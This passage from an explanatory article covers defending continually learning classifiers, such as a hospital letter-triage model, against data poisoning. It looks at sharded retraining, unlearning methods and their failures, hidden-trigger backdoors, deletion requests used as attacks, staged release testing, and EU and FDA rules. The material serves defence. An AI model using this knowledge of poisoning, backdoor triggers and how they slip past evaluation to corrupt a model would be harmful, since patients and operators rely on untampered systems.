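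They also divide each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the operator saves a copy before adding each new slice. If the bad data is in slice 40, retraining can start from the copy saved after slice 39. With S shards and R slices in each, the largest possible saving for one removal is a factor of

S × (R + 1) / 2

With 20 shards and 50 slices, the saving is 510-fold, but only if the bad data is in the last slice. On average, slicing saves about a third of the work, so the total saving is about 30-fold.

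The savings shrink further when there are several items to remove, because the items usually fall in different shards. In the researchers' tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight removals from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 removals from a set of pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

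Bourtoule and colleagues considered privacy requests, in which unrelated people ask for their data to be deleted, and explicitly excluded poisoning. A hospital that wants to remove one contributor can reduce retraining by keeping each person's corrections in a single shard. Suppose 200 nurses have supplied 100,000 corrections, and the hospital makes 20 shards of ten nurses each. The thief's 280 corrections are all in one shard, so the hospital retrains one model on about 4,720 corrections. If it had distributed the corrections at random, each shard would contain about 14 of the thief's, and all 20 models would need retraining.

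This arrangement also limits the harm before anyone notices it, because one nurse can influence only one of the 20 votes. But it limits the influence of the region's only paediatric cardiologist in the same way. Her corrections would teach one model to recognise a rare heart defect, and the other 19 would outvote it.

### Unlearning without retraining

Researchers have also looked for ways to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model without retraining it, which they call machine unlearning. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training changes the parameters θ in small steps that reduce the model's error L on an example:

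θ ← θ − η × ∇L(example)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. Gradient ascent replaces the minus with a plus and applies the formula to the bad examples, so the model gets worse at reproducing them. Other methods continue training on good data or retrain only the model's last layers.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method was given the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. In one test, 1,250 of 50,000 training images were poisoned to lower the model's overall accuracy. The images fell into ten categories, so random guessing would be about 10% accurate.

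| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 43.3% |
| More training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Further training on clean images nearly solved the problem in this case, while gradient ascent left the model unusable. But further training usually failed when the attacker wanted a particular image misclassified, and no method worked against every kind of attack. The results on images also didn't hold for a small language model that judged film reviews.

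Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more clean data doesn't push them back. Honest ratings on other subjects fail to cancel false ones for much the same reason.

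A common way to test unlearning is to guess from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given example. Most of the eight methods seemed to work by that test, even though a more sensitive one found traces of the poison. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* similarly warns that standard tests for language models use only direct questions about the deleted material, not determined attempts to extract it.

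More recent results are better, though they concern easier problems. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, poisoned models that summarise documents, for example by making their summaries toxic or factually wrong. They then searched for unusually influential training examples, checked these for suspicious content and applied gradient ascent to the suspicious ones. This restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, or 78–82% when the attackers adapted to the defence, and took between a sixth and a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining. The attacks had no hidden trigger, so the damage was visible in ordinary summaries.

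Their method also has to find the poisoned examples before removing them, and between 8% and 15% of the examples it flagged were harmless. That may be acceptable for news summaries. In a hospital, a specialist's correct label on a rare disease could also have an unusually large influence and so be flagged, so someone should read the flagged examples before deleting them.

Unlearning already seems practical for honest mistakes. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five methods on image classifiers trained with wrong labels. The largest test used 310,009 photographs of food, about a fifth of them mislabelled. The best method gave the mislabelled photographs random labels and briefly trained the model on these and the correctly labelled ones, which broke the wrong associations. It reached 73.1% accuracy in 41 minutes. Full retraining took 422 minutes and was about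 one percentage point more accurate, although the researchers ran each method only once.

In another of their tests, they replaced 60% of the training images with unrelated pictures and gave these arbitrary labels. Removing those pictures and retraining the model reduced its accuracy from 95.1% to 91.0%. The pictures had apparently taught the model something useful about images in general, and removing them left it with much less data. A hospital that finds a wrongly labelled letter should therefore correct the label if it can, instead of discarding the letter.

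Sometimes the operator has found only part of the bad data, or no longer has the training data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods quickly become less effective when the operator has identified less than 80% of the data to be removed. But Goel and colleagues removed one type of hidden trigger with only 10% of the bad examples, using a method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to them. Retraining without those examples could not have done this. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) deals with the case in which the training data is gone, as it was after the NHS sites in the COVID-19 study destroyed their memory cards. The operator makes a small set of examples with the same kind of fault and uses it to estimate which change in the parameters to subtract. This nearly eliminated hidden triggers in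 the paper's tests, but the operator has to know what kind of fault to imitate.

A request to delete data can itself be an attack. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies poisoned examples along with others that suppress their effect, and later asks the operator to delete the suppressing examples. The operator should therefore test a model after a deletion as carefully as after any other change.

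### Testing a new version before release

Removing a contribution is much easier before the model has trained on it. Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the loop*, propose a system that would learn from how doctors and pharmacists respond to warnings about drug interactions, but they leave open how often it should update. A cautious hospital could work in stages:

1. Hold each correction for 30 days before using it in training. The corrected letter still goes to the right clinic immediately, so the patient doesn't have to wait.
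2. Train a candidate version while the old one stays in use.
3. Test both versions on the reference set.
4. Compare their answers for each group of patients.
5. Run the candidate alongside the old version for a few weeks without acting on its answers.
6. Release it to one clinic, then to the others, and keep the old version.

The hold would have kept all 280 of the thief's corrections out of the model, because the hospital discovered the theft after two weeks. It would also delay the effect of a new guideline by a month, unless the hospital exempted corrections that a second person had confirmed.

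Step 4 can reveal failures that barely change the overall score. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 letters, including 40 urgent ones from one clinic. The old version makes 50 mistakes in all and misses two of the 40, while the candidate makes 56 and misses eight. Overall accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.4%, but the candidate misses four times as many of that clinic's urgent letters.

If the candidate gets six of those letters wrong that the old version got right, and gets none right that the old version got wrong, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 1 in 64. With 20 clinics and six changed answers in each, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 27%, so a clinician should read the six letters before anyone rejects the candidate. If the attack depends on a secret trigger that doesn't occur in the reference set, neither step 3 nor step 4 will reveal it.

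Abtahi and colleagues propose an untested side-by-side comparison that, for radiology, would include the two previous versions of the model. If the hospital retrains often, both could already be poisoned, since by the paper's estimates poisoning often goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. A hospital that retrains every month should therefore include a version at least a year old, and expect some disagreements between versions simply because medicine has changed.

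### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, for example when nurses accept a classifier's wrong suggestions and the classifier then trains on them. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Its general security duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear how far that duty covers a nurse who has permission to correct labels.

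These duties don't apply yet. An amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act will also require developers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A hospital that keeps logs for only six months will no longer have the ones it needs if poisoning takes a year to notice.

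In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, final since December 2024, describes how a maker can get approval for future changes in advance. The plan must describe the intended changes, assess their benefits and risks, and explain how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. For example, a plan might allow quarterly retraining on corrections from registered clinicians, provided that the new version misses no more urgent letters than the old one in any group of patients. The plan would not cover a version that failed this test. The guidance also allows automatic updates, but the maker must specify and validate them in advance, which would be hard for a system that changes after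 every click.

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give the most specific advice on records in *AI Data Security*, non-binding guidance published in May 2025. They recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from, in which people can add entries but not change old ones. They also recommend that anyone who revises a dataset, including one used for training on human feedback, sign the revision.
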